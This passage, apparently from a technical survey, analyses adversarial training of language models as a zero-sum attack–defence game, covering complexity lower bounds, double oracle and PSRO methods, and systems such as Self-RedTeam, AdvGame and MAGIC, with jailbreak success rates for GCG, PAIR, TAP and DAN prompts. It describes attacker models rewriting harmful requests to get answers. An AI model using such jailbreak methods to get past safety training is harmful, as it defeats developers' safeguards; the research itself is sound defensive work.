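The constants are large. For a gap of 0.1 with 99% probability, the formula in the proof gives about $4\times10^{12}$ rounds for a game with a million options per player, which is more than the $10^{12}$ entries in that game's whole payoff table. For $10^{94}$ options it gives $3\times10^{58}$ rounds. The theorem is useful for showing how the time grows with $N$, and a careful implementation might need far fewer rounds than the proof allows.

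Hazan and Koren remark that only one player has to use the method, while the other can best-respond. The running time should therefore depend on the number of options available to the player with fewer of them. In a prompt game that is the attacker, because there are far more possible rules for answering or refusing than there are prompts.

### A hard search problem

The matching lower bound starts from a puzzle that David Aldous studied in 1983. The puzzle uses all strings of $d$ bits, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. Each string has a whole-number height, and every string except one, the peak, has a higher neighbour. An algorithm can look up the height of any string and must determine whether the peak's height is even or odd.

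Always moving to a higher neighbour leads to the peak eventually, but the route can be extremely long. Looking up $2^{d/2}$ random strings first and climbing from the highest of them is faster. Probably only about $2^{d/2}$ strings are higher than that one, so the climb can't take many more steps than that. Hazan and Koren point out that their method similarly starts with a random guess and then makes a limited number of improvements.

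No algorithm does much better. Aldous proved a lower bound on the number of lookups, and Scott Aaronson improved it in 2006. He showed that any algorithm that makes fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d^2$ lookups will, for some arrangement of heights, give the right answer at most two thirds of the time.

### A game in which best responses reveal little

Hazan and Koren turn this puzzle into a zero-sum game. This account uses the version in Block and colleagues' appendix, which is easier to follow, but with payoffs of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1. Each player chooses one of $N=2^d$ strings. The attack succeeds if the attacker's string is higher than the defender's and fails otherwise, except when both players choose the peak. In that case, the attack succeeds if the peak's height is odd and fails if it is even.

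With four strings of heights 0 to 3, the table is:

| | Attack 0 | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defence 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The peak is odd here, so an attacker who plays it always succeeds, and the value of the game is 1. If the peak were even, a defender who played it would stop every attack, and the value would be 0. Estimating the value to within 1/4 is therefore enough to tell whether the peak is even or odd. The game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so the only difficulty is finding one string.

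The oracles are little help with this. If the defender mixes defences 0 and 1, attacks 2 and 3 both succeed every time, and a perfect attack finder may return either. On a large cube, any string higher than everything in the defender's mixture is a best response. Unless the mixture contains the peak, its highest string has a higher neighbour, so the attack finder can always return a neighbour of a string in the mixture. The defender's oracle can be even less informative. If a mixture of attacks leaves out the peak, its highest string, used as a defence, already stops every attack in the mixture, so the oracle can return a string from its own input.

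A best response is therefore worth no more than one step uphill, which an algorithm could have found by looking up neighbours. The proof turns this into a bound on time:

1. Take any algorithm that estimates the value of such games in time $t$, and run it on a game built from unknown heights.
2. When it calls a best-response oracle, look up the heights of all the strings on its list and of their neighbours. If one of the listed strings is the peak, read off whether its height is even or odd and stop. Otherwise these heights are enough to work out a correct best response.
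3. The algorithm spends at least one unit of time on each string it lists. In time $t$ it can list at most $t$ strings, so answering all its calls takes at most about $t(d+1)$ lookups. Payoff lookups fit within the same limit.
4. The puzzle requires about $2^{d/2}/d^2$ lookups, so $t$ must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d^3}=\frac{\sqrt N}{(\log_2 N)^3}.$$

For $N=10^{94}$, the logarithmic factor reduces $\sqrt{N}=10^{47}$ to about $3\times10^{39}$ steps, times a constant that the proof does not specify. At a billion steps a second, $3\times10^{39}$ steps would take about $10^{23}$ years.

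A developer playing this game would also see no sign of progress. As long as neither player's mixture contains the peak, some attack succeeds against every defence in the defender's mixture, and some defence stops every attack in the attacker's. The duality gap therefore stays at exactly 1, even when the search is one step from the peak.

Block and colleagues also allow an algorithm to put negative weights on the options in its list, which could make a string with a low height the best response. So they need heights with a single lowest point as well as a single peak. They get these by joining two copies of the cube and reversing the sign of every height in the second.

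### Few calls with long lists

The bound applies to total time, and Block and colleagues note that it does not rule out an algorithm that makes one call with an enormous list. In the game of heights, one call would be enough, because the attacker's best response to an equal mixture of all $N$ strings is the peak, which beats every other string. But writing that list takes $N$ steps, which is worse than the $\sqrt N$ method.

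They close this gap for oracles with a small error $\zeta$, meaning that the returned option is within $\zeta$ of the best. For such an oracle, a random sample of about $(\log N)/\zeta^2$ entries can stand in for a long list, for the same reason that short lists of options are enough in Lipton and Young's theorem. Each call then reveals only the neighbourhood of a short list. It follows that some games require at least

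$$\frac{\zeta^2\sqrt N}{(\log N)^4}$$

calls, up to a constant, from any learner that picks one of $N$ options per round and wants an average regret below 1/200. With $\zeta=0.1$ and $10^{94}$ options, this is about $10^{35}$ calls. Any real attack search has some error, so this version is closer to practice than the one with exact oracles.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that keep changing

The same training oracle is far more powerful when the attacks come from a fixed source. Suppose a developer with $N$ possible defences collects attacks at random from one source and calls the oracle once to find the defence that does best on the sample. By a standard sampling bound, this defence is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one for the whole source, with probability $1-\delta$, if the sample contains

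$$\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attacks. With $10^{94}$ defences, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 44,000 attacks are enough. Against an opponent who can send anything, the same developer may need $10^{47}$ steps. Hazan and Koren describe this difference, between $\log N$ and $\sqrt N$, as an exponential gap.

Their appendix contains a second hard case that shows why so much computation is needed. Suppose there are a million defences, split into 1,000 numbered groups of 1,000. Each group contains one good defence in a random position, and the other 999 stop nothing. There are also 1,000 attacks that matter, numbered 1 to 1,000. The good defence in group 500 stops attacks 1 to 500 but none of the later ones, and the other groups follow the same pattern. The good defence in the last group therefore stops all 1,000 attacks.

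If the attacks arrive in order, a developer who retrains after each one can lose every time. After attack 500, the oracle may return the good defence from group 500, which stops every attack seen so far but fails against attack 501. To do better, the developer must find the good defence in a later group by testing candidates one at a time. Hazan and Koren prove that, with $N$ defences, any method with an average regret below 1/2 must examine at least $\sqrt N/4$ of them on average. This bound is 250 for a million defences and $2.5\times10^{46}$ for $10^{94}$.

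Now suppose the developer gets a random sample of the same 1,000 attacks. The oracle returns a good defence from the highest-numbered group in the sample or from a later one, so the defence fails only against attacks numbered higher than any in the sample. With a sample of nine attacks, the defence fails on average against at most about a tenth of the full set.

The attacker in this example fixes its sequence of attacks before play begins and never reacts to the defender. Retraining still fails because each new attack differs from the earlier ones in the respect that matters. An adaptive attacker can do as much damage. The difficulty of facing an opponent therefore begins as soon as past attacks stop being a fair sample of future ones.

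Results about classifiers support this reading. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) studies a learner that labels items one at a time, as a prompt filter does, and sees the correct label after each guess. The paper assumes that some rule in a given class always gives the correct label. A learner that knows the whole class can then make at most $d_L$ mistakes, where $d_L$ is the class's Littlestone dimension. A learner that can reach the rules only through an oracle that fits labelled data may make on the order of $2^{d_L}$ mistakes, however often it calls the oracle. For $d_L=20$, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20.

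The learner avoids this exponential growth if it sees all the items in advance, even without their labels. It can then use the oracle to find every labelling that the rules allow on those items, and make at most $d_L$ mistakes. The number of oracle calls is polynomial in the number of items, although the exponent grows with the complexity of the class. A developer could prepare this way only by knowing which prompts would arrive, and attackers don't reveal their prompts in advance.

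Making too few calls is also a problem, because it raises regret. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) drops the assumption that some rule is always right and limits the learner to $Q$ calls over $T$ rounds, with $Q$ much smaller than $\sqrt T$. The average regret is then at least of order $1/Q$, even for some classes with $d_L=1$. A developer who retrained a filter a fixed number of times and then stopped could therefore have average regret that never falls to zero.

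### What this means for prompt games

The lower bound applies to algorithms that must work on every payoff table, so it does not prove that prompt games are hard. In the game of heights, a successful attack reveals almost nothing except one slightly stronger attack. A successful prompt usually reveals more, because related prompts tend to succeed too, and the same prompt tends to work on related models. Nobody has shown whether success rates on language models make the best options hard to find in the way the heights do.

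The hard games also depend on how the attack finder breaks ties. Suppose all heights differ and the attack finder chooses at random among equally successful attacks. A developer could start with the lowest string, ask for an attack that beats it, use that attack as the next defence, and repeat. Each answer would skip about half of the remaining strings on average, so the developer would reach the peak of a game with $10^{94}$ strings after about 217 calls. A different construction might still establish the bound without ties, as happened with the slow examples for fictitious play.

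The bound applies only when both players have many options, so it is consistent with the fast case in which a developer keeps weights on 1,000 fixed defences. If the defender in the game of heights could use only 1,000 strings, none of which was the peak, a single call to the attack finder would return an attack that beats them all, which would determine the value of this smaller game.

A developer with a perfect attack finder can therefore find the exact worst case of any defence they already have with one call. But even with a perfect training procedure as well, they are not guaranteed in general to find a better defence quickly. Any proof that prompt games can be solved quickly must rely on some further property of prompts, models or attackers.

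## Which kinds of structure make a very large game solvable?

A game over prompts may be easier than its size suggests if good play needs only a few of the options. The double oracle method looks for those few without listing the rest. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced it for a robot that must cross a room while an opponent decides where to put sensors. Each player starts with a list of one option, and every round has three steps:

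1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only the options on their lists.
2. Ask a best-response oracle for each player's best option in the full game against the opponent's strategy from step 1.
3. Add these options to the lists, or stop if both are already there.

When the method stops, neither player has a better reply in the full game, so the solution of the small game also solves the full one.

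Take the game with defences A and B, in which attack X succeeds only against A (with probability 0.6) and Y only against B (with probability 0.3). Add a thousand weak attacks that each succeed with probability 0.1 against both defences. Starting from A and X, the method needs three rounds:

| Round | Lists | Defender's strategy in the small game | Its worst case in the full game | New options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
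| 1 | A; X | A | 0.6 | defence B |
| 2 | A, B; X | B | 0.3 | attack Y |
| 3 | A, B; X, Y | A a third of the time | 0.2 | none |

The weak attacks never enter the list because the attacker always has something better.

In the robot problem, with 92 possible sensor placements on a grid of 135 by 113 cells, the method took 30 rounds and 18 seconds. Solving the linear program for the whole game took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. But the robot's best response is a shortest path, which a standard algorithm finds quickly and exactly, and no such algorithm exists for finding the best prompt.

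### Trained models as options

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact best response with a trained one. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats each policy, usually a neural network, as a single option. In a prompt game, an attacker's policy would be a model that writes prompts, and a defender's policy would be a model that answers them. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the game over all policies as intractable because each player has so many. PSRO therefore keeps only the policies it has trained.

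In each round, PSRO trains a new policy for each player against a mixture of the opponent's existing policies. It then estimates the missing entries of the payoff table by playing the policies against each other. A meta-strategy solver chooses the mixture for the next round. If it chooses an equilibrium of the current table, PSRO is the double oracle method with trained responses. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives alternating best response.

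Lanctot and colleagues warn against always training new policies against an exact equilibrium of the small table. A new policy is then never trained against opponents that the equilibrium gives zero probability, and it may play badly against them. To prevent this, they give every earlier policy a minimum probability, so a defender keeps training against old attackers that the current equilibrium leaves out.

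With 50 policies per player, the table has 2,500 entries, and estimating each one takes many plays. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these plays as the method's main use of computation.

Training can also miss the best response. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on how much a player could gain by deviating. They call a pair of strategies that the available search could not improve a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium. PSRO with equilibrium mixtures still converges in finite games if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, but this may take very many rounds.

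### When the small game keeps growing

McMahan and colleagues prove that the double oracle method converges because the lists must eventually contain every option, which makes the small game identical to the full game. This proof does not rule out the method adding all $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens before it stops. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives two examples that show when this matters.

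In the matching game, both players choose a string of $k$ bits, and one player, say the attacker, wins only if the strings are the same. The defender should then choose uniformly among all $2^k$ strings, so the method needs every string to find the exact equilibrium. It finds an approximate equilibrium much sooner. After 20 rounds, both players have the same ten strings on their lists, and the duality gap is 0.1 however long the strings are.

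The second example has no such shortcut. Both players name a number from 0 to $n-1$, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to name $n-1$. If the largest number on the lists is 57, naming 58 always does better than naming anything higher, because both beat everything on the lists but only 58 earns the extra point against 57. The largest number on the lists therefore rises by at most one per round. With 20-bit numbers and random starting points, the method needs at least 350,000 rounds on average, and each further bit doubles this.

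In the game of heights from the previous section, an attack finder that broke ties at random would have skipped most of the climb. In the number game, every best response is unique, so tie-breaking cannot help. Yet Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice the method tends to converge in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list. Practical games must therefore have some structure that the number game lacks.

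### How long an arms race can last

The number game is slow because it contains a long arms race, in which each new defence stops all the earlier attacks and each new attack beats all the existing defences. With 1 for a successful attack, an arms race of four steps looks like this:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
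| Defence 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Defence 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The threshold dimension is the size of the largest such staircase anywhere in the payoff table. In the number game, it is almost as large as the list of numbers. In the matching game, a staircase cannot have two steps, because defence 1 would have to fail against two attacks and each defence in that game fails against only one.

If training only memorised attacks, each retraining would block just the prompts found so far, and the developer and attack finder could keep alternating until every successful prompt had been found. Real training generalises, so blocking one prompt usually blocks related ones, and each round of retraining removes many attacks at once.

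The Littlestone dimension is a second measure of the same kind. It is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on a learner who knows every rule in a class. Suppose a class contains the filters that block prompts longer than some whole-number limit from 0 to 7 tokens. The opponent first sends a prompt of 4 tokens. Whichever answer the learner gives, the opponent can call it wrong and four limits will still fit. The second prompt leaves two limits and the third leaves one, so the opponent can force three mistakes and the dimension is 3.

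If each filter blocks exactly one prompt, the learner can let everything through until its first mistake, which reveals the blocked prompt. The dimension is therefore 1, even if there are $10^{94}$ such filters. In general, forcing $L$ mistakes takes at least $2^L$ different rules, so the dimension of a class of $N$ rules is at most $\log_2 N$ and can be far smaller.

Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, use these dimensions to prove that a variant of the double oracle method converges, even in some games with infinitely many options. In their variant the players take turns:

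1. The defender, free to use any defence, solves the game against the attacker's current list and adds the defences in its solution to its own list.
2. The attacker, free to use any attack, does the same against the defender's new list.
3. The method stops when a player's additions improve the value of the small game for that player by no more than $\varepsilon$.

At each step, one player has only a short list of options, as when a developer has 1,000 fixed defences. The players can solve the step if that player uses multiplicative weights over the list and the other plays best responses.

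If the method continues for a long time, it must have built a staircase. The defender's mixture in each round does well against all the attacks listed before it, and the attacker's mixture does well against all the defences listed so far. These are the zeros and ones of the pattern, with mixtures in place of single options. Assos and colleagues prove that a finite Littlestone dimension limits the length of such staircases of mixtures. When every attack either always succeeds or always fails, the number of rounds is at most about

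$$C^{\,L/\varepsilon^2},$$

where $L$ is the larger of the two players' Littlestone dimensions and $C$ is a constant that they do not specify. For success probabilities between 0 and 1, they replace $L$ with a similar dimension that ignores small differences in payoff.

The number of prompts does not appear in this bound, but the bound is still enormous. Even if $C$ were only 2, a dimension of 1 and a gap of 0.1 would give $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ rounds. A dimension of 2 would give about $10^{60}$, which is more than the $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ of Hazan and Koren's method for $10^{94}$ prompts. Assos and colleagues expect their method to stop much earlier in many games. The matching game supports this expectation, since it has dimension 1 and the ordinary double oracle method reaches a gap of 0.1 in 20 rounds.

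The theorem is consistent with Hazan and Koren's lower bound because their hard games have a large Littlestone dimension. The game of heights with $N$ strings has a dimension of about $\log_2 N$. The new bound is exponential in the dimension, so for this game it is a power of $N$ and allows at least the $\sqrt N$ steps that the game requires.

To use the theorem, a developer would need to know the dimension of a real prompt game. Assos and colleagues work with abstract games and do not measure it for language models. A direct calculation is also unlikely, because they cite results showing that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even approximate the Littlestone dimension of a class from its complete table. A developer could instead save the models and attacks from each round of adversarial training, test every attack on every model, and look for staircases in the resulting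 table. The threshold dimension must be at least as large as the longest staircase found. Finding only short staircases would be encouraging, but longer ones could still exist among models and attacks that nobody has tried.

### Naming the larger integer

A game whose payoffs form an infinite staircase can have no value. Suppose each player names a positive whole number, with no upper limit, and the attack succeeds if the attacker's number is at least as large as the defender's. If the defender commits to a probability distribution first, the attacker can pick a number so large that the defender exceeds it less than 1% of the time. The attack then succeeds with probability above 0.99, and larger numbers can bring this as close to 1 as the attacker likes. If the attacker commits first, the defender can push the probability towards 0 in the same way. Whoever commits second can therefore win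 almost every time, even though both players may randomise, so no equilibrium exists. Assos and colleagues credit this observation to Hanneke, Livni and Moran.

Prompt games avoid this problem because every language model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can read at once. The attacker therefore has finitely many prompts, and this gives the game a value even if the defender has infinitely many options. A finite limit can still leave the game hard to solve. If the players may name numbers only up to $10^{94}$, both should name $10^{94}$, but a double oracle method whose oracles always return the smallest winning number would reach it only by going up one number at a time.

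### Attackers who cannot concentrate

In all the slow games, the attacker can put its whole weight on one carefully chosen option. Block and colleagues study what happens when it cannot. They fix a base distribution $\mu$, which for prompts could be the text that an ordinary language model writes. The attacker may choose a new distribution $p$ in each round, but $p$ must be $\sigma$-smooth, which means that

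$$p(a)\le\frac{\mu(a)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for every prompt } a,$$

where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\sigma=1$ the attacker has to use $\mu$ itself, and smaller values give it more freedom. If $\mu$ is uniform over a million prompts and $\sigma=0.01$, no prompt may have a probability above 1 in 10,000.

Block and colleagues prove that a learner can then do well with a single call to a training oracle per round. Their result applies to rules with two possible answers, such as filters that block or allow a prompt. If $d$ is the largest number of prompts that the class of rules can label in every possible way (its VC dimension), the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

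$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln T}{\sigma\,T}}.$$

If we ignore the logarithm and the constant, reaching an average regret of $\varepsilon$ takes $d/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For $d=10$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 100,000 rounds, whether there are a million prompts or $10^{94}$.

Before each oracle call, the learner draws prompts from $\mu$, gives them random weights, and adds them to its data as invented examples. The oracle then returns the best rule on the real and invented examples together. Alternating best response fails because the learner switches to whatever rule best fits the latest attacks, and the random weights prevent this.

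Smoothness helps because it keeps the attacker's choice close to a random draw. Block and colleagues show that a smooth attacker can be treated as choosing among $k$ prompts drawn from $\mu$, and that this description is exact except with probability at most $e^{-\sigma k}$. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $k=500$, that probability is below 1%. The attacker can still choose the worst of 500 ordinary prompts, but it cannot invent a prompt that ordinary text would almost never contain.

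If $\mu$ is uniform over $N$ prompts and $\sigma=1/N$, the condition allows any distribution, so the games must become hard again as $\sigma$ shrinks. Block and colleagues prove this with a lower bound of about $1/\sqrt\sigma$ on the total computing time of learners that commit to a rule before seeing the next prompt. With unlimited computation, regret would depend only logarithmically on $\sigma$.

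The restriction also weakens the developer's guarantee. An attacker's best $\sigma$-smooth reply spreads its weight over the most successful prompts that make up a share $\sigma$ of ordinary text. Solving the restricted game with $\sigma=0.01$ therefore limits the average success rate over the most dangerous 1% of ordinary prompts, but a single prompt outside ordinary text could still succeed every time. Human attackers are also unlikely to satisfy the restriction, since thousands of them can copy the same working jailbreak.

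The learner must also be able to sample from $\mu$. Block and colleagues describe a class of rules with $d=1$ for which a learner that does not know $\mu$ does no better than guessing for the first $1/\sigma$ rounds. A developer that trains its own attacker can sample from the model it started with, but nobody can supply the distribution behind all future human attacks. Block and colleagues do not estimate $\sigma$ for language models.

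### Do penalties make a trained attacker smooth?

AdvGame uses a penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$ to keep the attacker close to its original model. The link described next, between such penalties and smoothness, is an inference from the formulas, taking $\mu$ to be the original model's text.

Suppose the attacker's reward is its success probability $r(a)$, which lies between 0 and 1. With the penalty, its best distribution takes the same form as the defender's in AdvGame:

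$$p(a)=\frac{\mu(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $r(a)$ is never negative, $Z$ is at least 1, so $p(a)$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}\mu(a)$. An attacker that optimises exactly is therefore $\sigma$-smooth with $\sigma=e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ this is about 0.00005, and the formula above gives 22 million rounds for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. That is far too many for a large model, but it is a finite number that does not depend on how many prompts there are.

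Real training may not produce such an attacker, because the penalty limits only an average. An attacker could write ordinary text 99% of the time and otherwise send one particular prompt that has probability $10^{-94}$ under $\mu$. Its penalty would be only about 0.2 at $\beta=0.1$, but it would be smooth only for $\sigma$ below about $10^{-92}$. An exact optimiser would not do this, because the prompt raises its success rate by at most 0.01, but a badly trained attacker might. A developer could check smoothness by comparing the probabilities that the trained and original models give to sampled attacks, but the sample might miss the worst ratio and make the attacker look smoother than it is.

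### Penalties and the last iterate

Penalties also affect whether play settles down. The guarantees for fictitious play and multiplicative weights cover only the average over all rounds. A last iterate (the players' current strategies) that came close to an equilibrium would be much more convenient. Without penalties, alternating best response in the game with A and B cycles forever.

Now let both players pay a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a half-and-half mixture. Each player's best response becomes a smooth function of the other's strategy instead of a jump from one option to another. If $p$ is the probability of A and $q$ the probability of X, the best responses are

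$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.9q-0.3)/\beta}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.3-0.9p)/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.3$, alternating best response settles at $p\approx0.36$, where the defender's worst case is 0.217, compared with a game value of 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the players overshoot, and $p$ eventually swings between about 0.93 and 0.003. If each player moves only a tenth of the way towards its best response in each round, play settles again at $p\approx0.30$, where the worst case is 0.210.

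In any finite zero-sum game, penalizing both players in this way leaves exactly one equilibrium, and the current strategies converge to it if the steps are small enough. This solution is called a quantal response equilibrium, and Bighashdel and colleagues list it among the targets that researchers have used in PSRO to avoid training too narrowly against one exact equilibrium. The result assumes that players adjust probabilities directly. Training a language model changes its weights instead, and a small change in weights can alter many responses at once, so the result does not prove that such training will converge.

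The penalised equilibrium is also not the equilibrium of the original game. Suppose the defender has $n$ defences and pays for moving away from an equal mixture of them, while the attacker pays for moving away from $\mu$. The penalised defence $x^*$ then satisfies

$$M(x^*,a)\;\le\;v+\beta\left(\ln n+\ln\frac{1}{\mu(a)}\right)$$

for every prompt $a$, where $v$ is the value of the game without penalties. The last term is what the attacker would pay to send $a$ every time, and $\beta\ln n$ is the most that the defender would pay to switch to its best unpenalised mixture. The guarantee is therefore weakest for prompts that look least like ordinary text. If the original model would write an attack with probability $10^{-20}$, the last term is 4.6 at $\beta=0.1$, which guarantees nothing because no success rate exceeds 1.

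Paulus and colleagues' results for AdvGame fit this pattern. The defender resisted readable attacks better than unreadable strings, although the search for those strings also had access to the model's weights.

Reducing $\beta$ strengthens the guarantee but loosens the smoothness bound $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\mu$ is uniform over the $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires $\beta$ to be less than 0.0005. The bound is then far larger than the number of prompts, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

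## How do research systems train an attacker and a defender together?

Researchers have been training language models to attack and defend against each other since at least 2023. The defenders usually become much harder to jailbreak than the models they started from, although none of these systems meets the conditions of the convergence theorems. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented *Red Teaming Game* as the first game-theoretic study of such attacks on language models. Three later systems are Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues), AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) and MAGIC (Wen and colleagues).

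In the three later systems, a round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless.
2. It rewrites the request to provoke the wrong reaction, which is an answer if the request is harmful and a refusal if it is harmless.
3. The defender responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original.
4. A judge model assesses the result, and training updates one or both players.

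The Red Teaming Game uses conversations of up to three turns instead. The first attack comes from a human-written collection, and the attacker model writes the later ones. The judge gives each response a score, which is positive if the response is harmful.

| | Red Teaming Game | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | separate models | one model in both roles | separate models | separate models |
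| Billions of parameters | 3 | 3 to 14 | 7 and 8 | 7 to 14 |
| Attacker's reward | higher cost | opposite of the defender's, plus terms for format and meaning | making the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests | opposite of the defender's, plus a term for format |
| Training method | PPO | Re++ | preference losses | GRPO |
| Opponent in training | mixture of all earlier models | current model | moving average of recent weights | current model, held fixed |

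### How much each system remembers

Fictitious play and multiplicative weights need a record of past play, because their guarantees apply to the average over all rounds. Only the Red Teaming Game keeps such a record. It is a form of PSRO, so each player trains its next model against a mixture of all the models its opponent has stored. Ma and colleagues mention setting the mixture with an equilibrium solver or with equal weights, as in fictitious play.

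Self-RedTeam and MAGIC train only against the current opponent. A defender trained this way can lose its resistance to attacks the attacker no longer uses, which is how alternating best response cycles. Self-RedTeam sends half of its plain requests to the defender unchanged, which keeps plain requests in training, but disguises the attacker used earlier can still disappear.

AdvGame falls between these two approaches. It keeps a second copy of each player, whose weights are a moving average of that player's recent weights, and these copies write all the prompts and responses used in training. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each update moves the average 5% of the way to the current weights. Nearly two thirds of the average would then come from the last 20 updates, in a run of up to 1,000. Their printed formula instead gives the newest weights a 95%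 share, which would mean almost no averaging. Either way, the average is a single model, which may not behave like one drawn at random from the models that were averaged.

Removing the moving average from the main version of AdvGame raised the share of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded from 4.7% to 19.9% on the HarmBench test set and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues attribute the moving average's benefit to smoother, more stable updates. Training against past attackers seems less likely to be the main reason, because adding the moving average to a version of AdvGame that uses a different training method, GRPO, raised the HarmBench figure from 14.9% to 33.6%. If past attackers were the main reason, the GRPO version should have improved too, unless GRPO's difficulty with text written by another model hid the improvement.

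### How the players learn

All the systems use reinforcement learning rather than computing a true best response. A model produces outputs, the judge assesses them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The Red Teaming Game comes closest to best responses, because each new model trains at length against a fixed mixture. In one iteration, the defender's reward levelled off after about 16,000 prompts for the human-written attacks and about 6,000 for the attacker's follow-ups. MAGIC also trains each player for a number of steps against a fixed opponent. Its training method, GRPO, samples a group of outputs and compares each one with the group's average. For an output with reward $r_i$, the training signal is

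$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame instead train each player in small steps against an opponent that keeps changing. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles, and training compares each output's score with the average for its role. Suppose the defender wins nine rounds out of ten, and a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The average over both roles is 0, so using it would discourage each failed attack as strongly as it encouraged the successful one. The attacker's own average is −0.8, which puts a failed attack slightly below average and the successful one far above it. Liu and colleagues found separate averages critical for training one model on opposite rewards.

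AdvGame learns from comparisons. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender gives two responses to each. The judge picks the better response to each prompt and then the better attack. If $b_+$ is the preferred response to prompt $a$ and $b_-$ the other, the main version's loss for the defender is

$$\log\left(1+\left[\frac{\pi(b_-\mid a)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_-\mid a)}{\pi(b_+\mid a)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_+\mid a)}\right]^{\beta}\right),$$

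where $\pi$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The loss falls when training makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference model. The judge compares the two attacks by the defender's better response to each, so the attacker practises against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. This gave a slightly better final defender.

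### Did anyone measure the duality gap?

Ma and colleagues report that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. In a game with two players and opposite payoffs, exploitability is the same as the duality gap. Its unit is the judge's cost score, so a gap of 0.8 does not translate into an attack success rate. The true gap may be larger, because nobody can compute exact best responses for language models.

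The other three papers give no duality gap. Wen and colleagues come closest, by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages on 320 HarmBench requests, which is a good way to check whether a defender has forgotten old attacks. They report that the attacker improved early, the defender adapted quickly, and the game then settled into an equilibrium. But stable results show only that these two training procedures stopped producing improvements. When they ran other attack methods on the finished 7-billion-parameter defender, the strongest still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench test cases.

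The results for AdvGame give a rough lower bound on its duality gap, if the payoff is the share of HarmBench test cases that an attacker breaks. Against the Qwen defender, AdvGame's trained attacker broke 11.3% of cases with ten attempts at each. GCG, which searches for unreadable strings, broke 25.3%. If the rules allow GCG, the attacker could gain 14 percentage points by switching to it, so the duality gap is at least 0.14. PAIR and TAP, which write readable attacks, broke fewer cases than the trained attacker. With only readable text allowed, switching would have gained the attacker nothing on Qwen in these tests and about 3 points on Llama.

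### Three groups test the same defender

Paulus and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues, both tested the version of Self-RedTeam that its developers had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their results are a partial check on those of Liu and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after Self-RedTeam training. In the first four rows, the rate is the share of prompts that succeed from fixed collections of disguised harmful prompts. In the last row, it is the share of test cases that PAIR breaks by adapting its prompts to the model.

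| Test | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 70.1 → 44.2 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 16.8 | 36.3 → 23.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 22.0 | 36.5 → 25.5 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 32.7 → 32.3 |
| PAIR | 30.5 → 18.5 | 45.0 → 37.2 | 44.4 → 31.9 |

The gains on the first three tests hold up well. On DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks collected from the internet, the other groups found almost no improvement. Against PAIR, Liu and colleagues found a 39% reduction, while the others found 17% and 28%. These disagreements do not show that anyone made a mistake, because the groups used different judges and the released model may differ from the one in the latest version of the paper.

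Since both groups compared their own system with Self-RedTeam, it can serve as a common yardstick for AdvGame and MAGIC. These are the shares of HarmBench test cases that three adaptive attacks broke, in percent:

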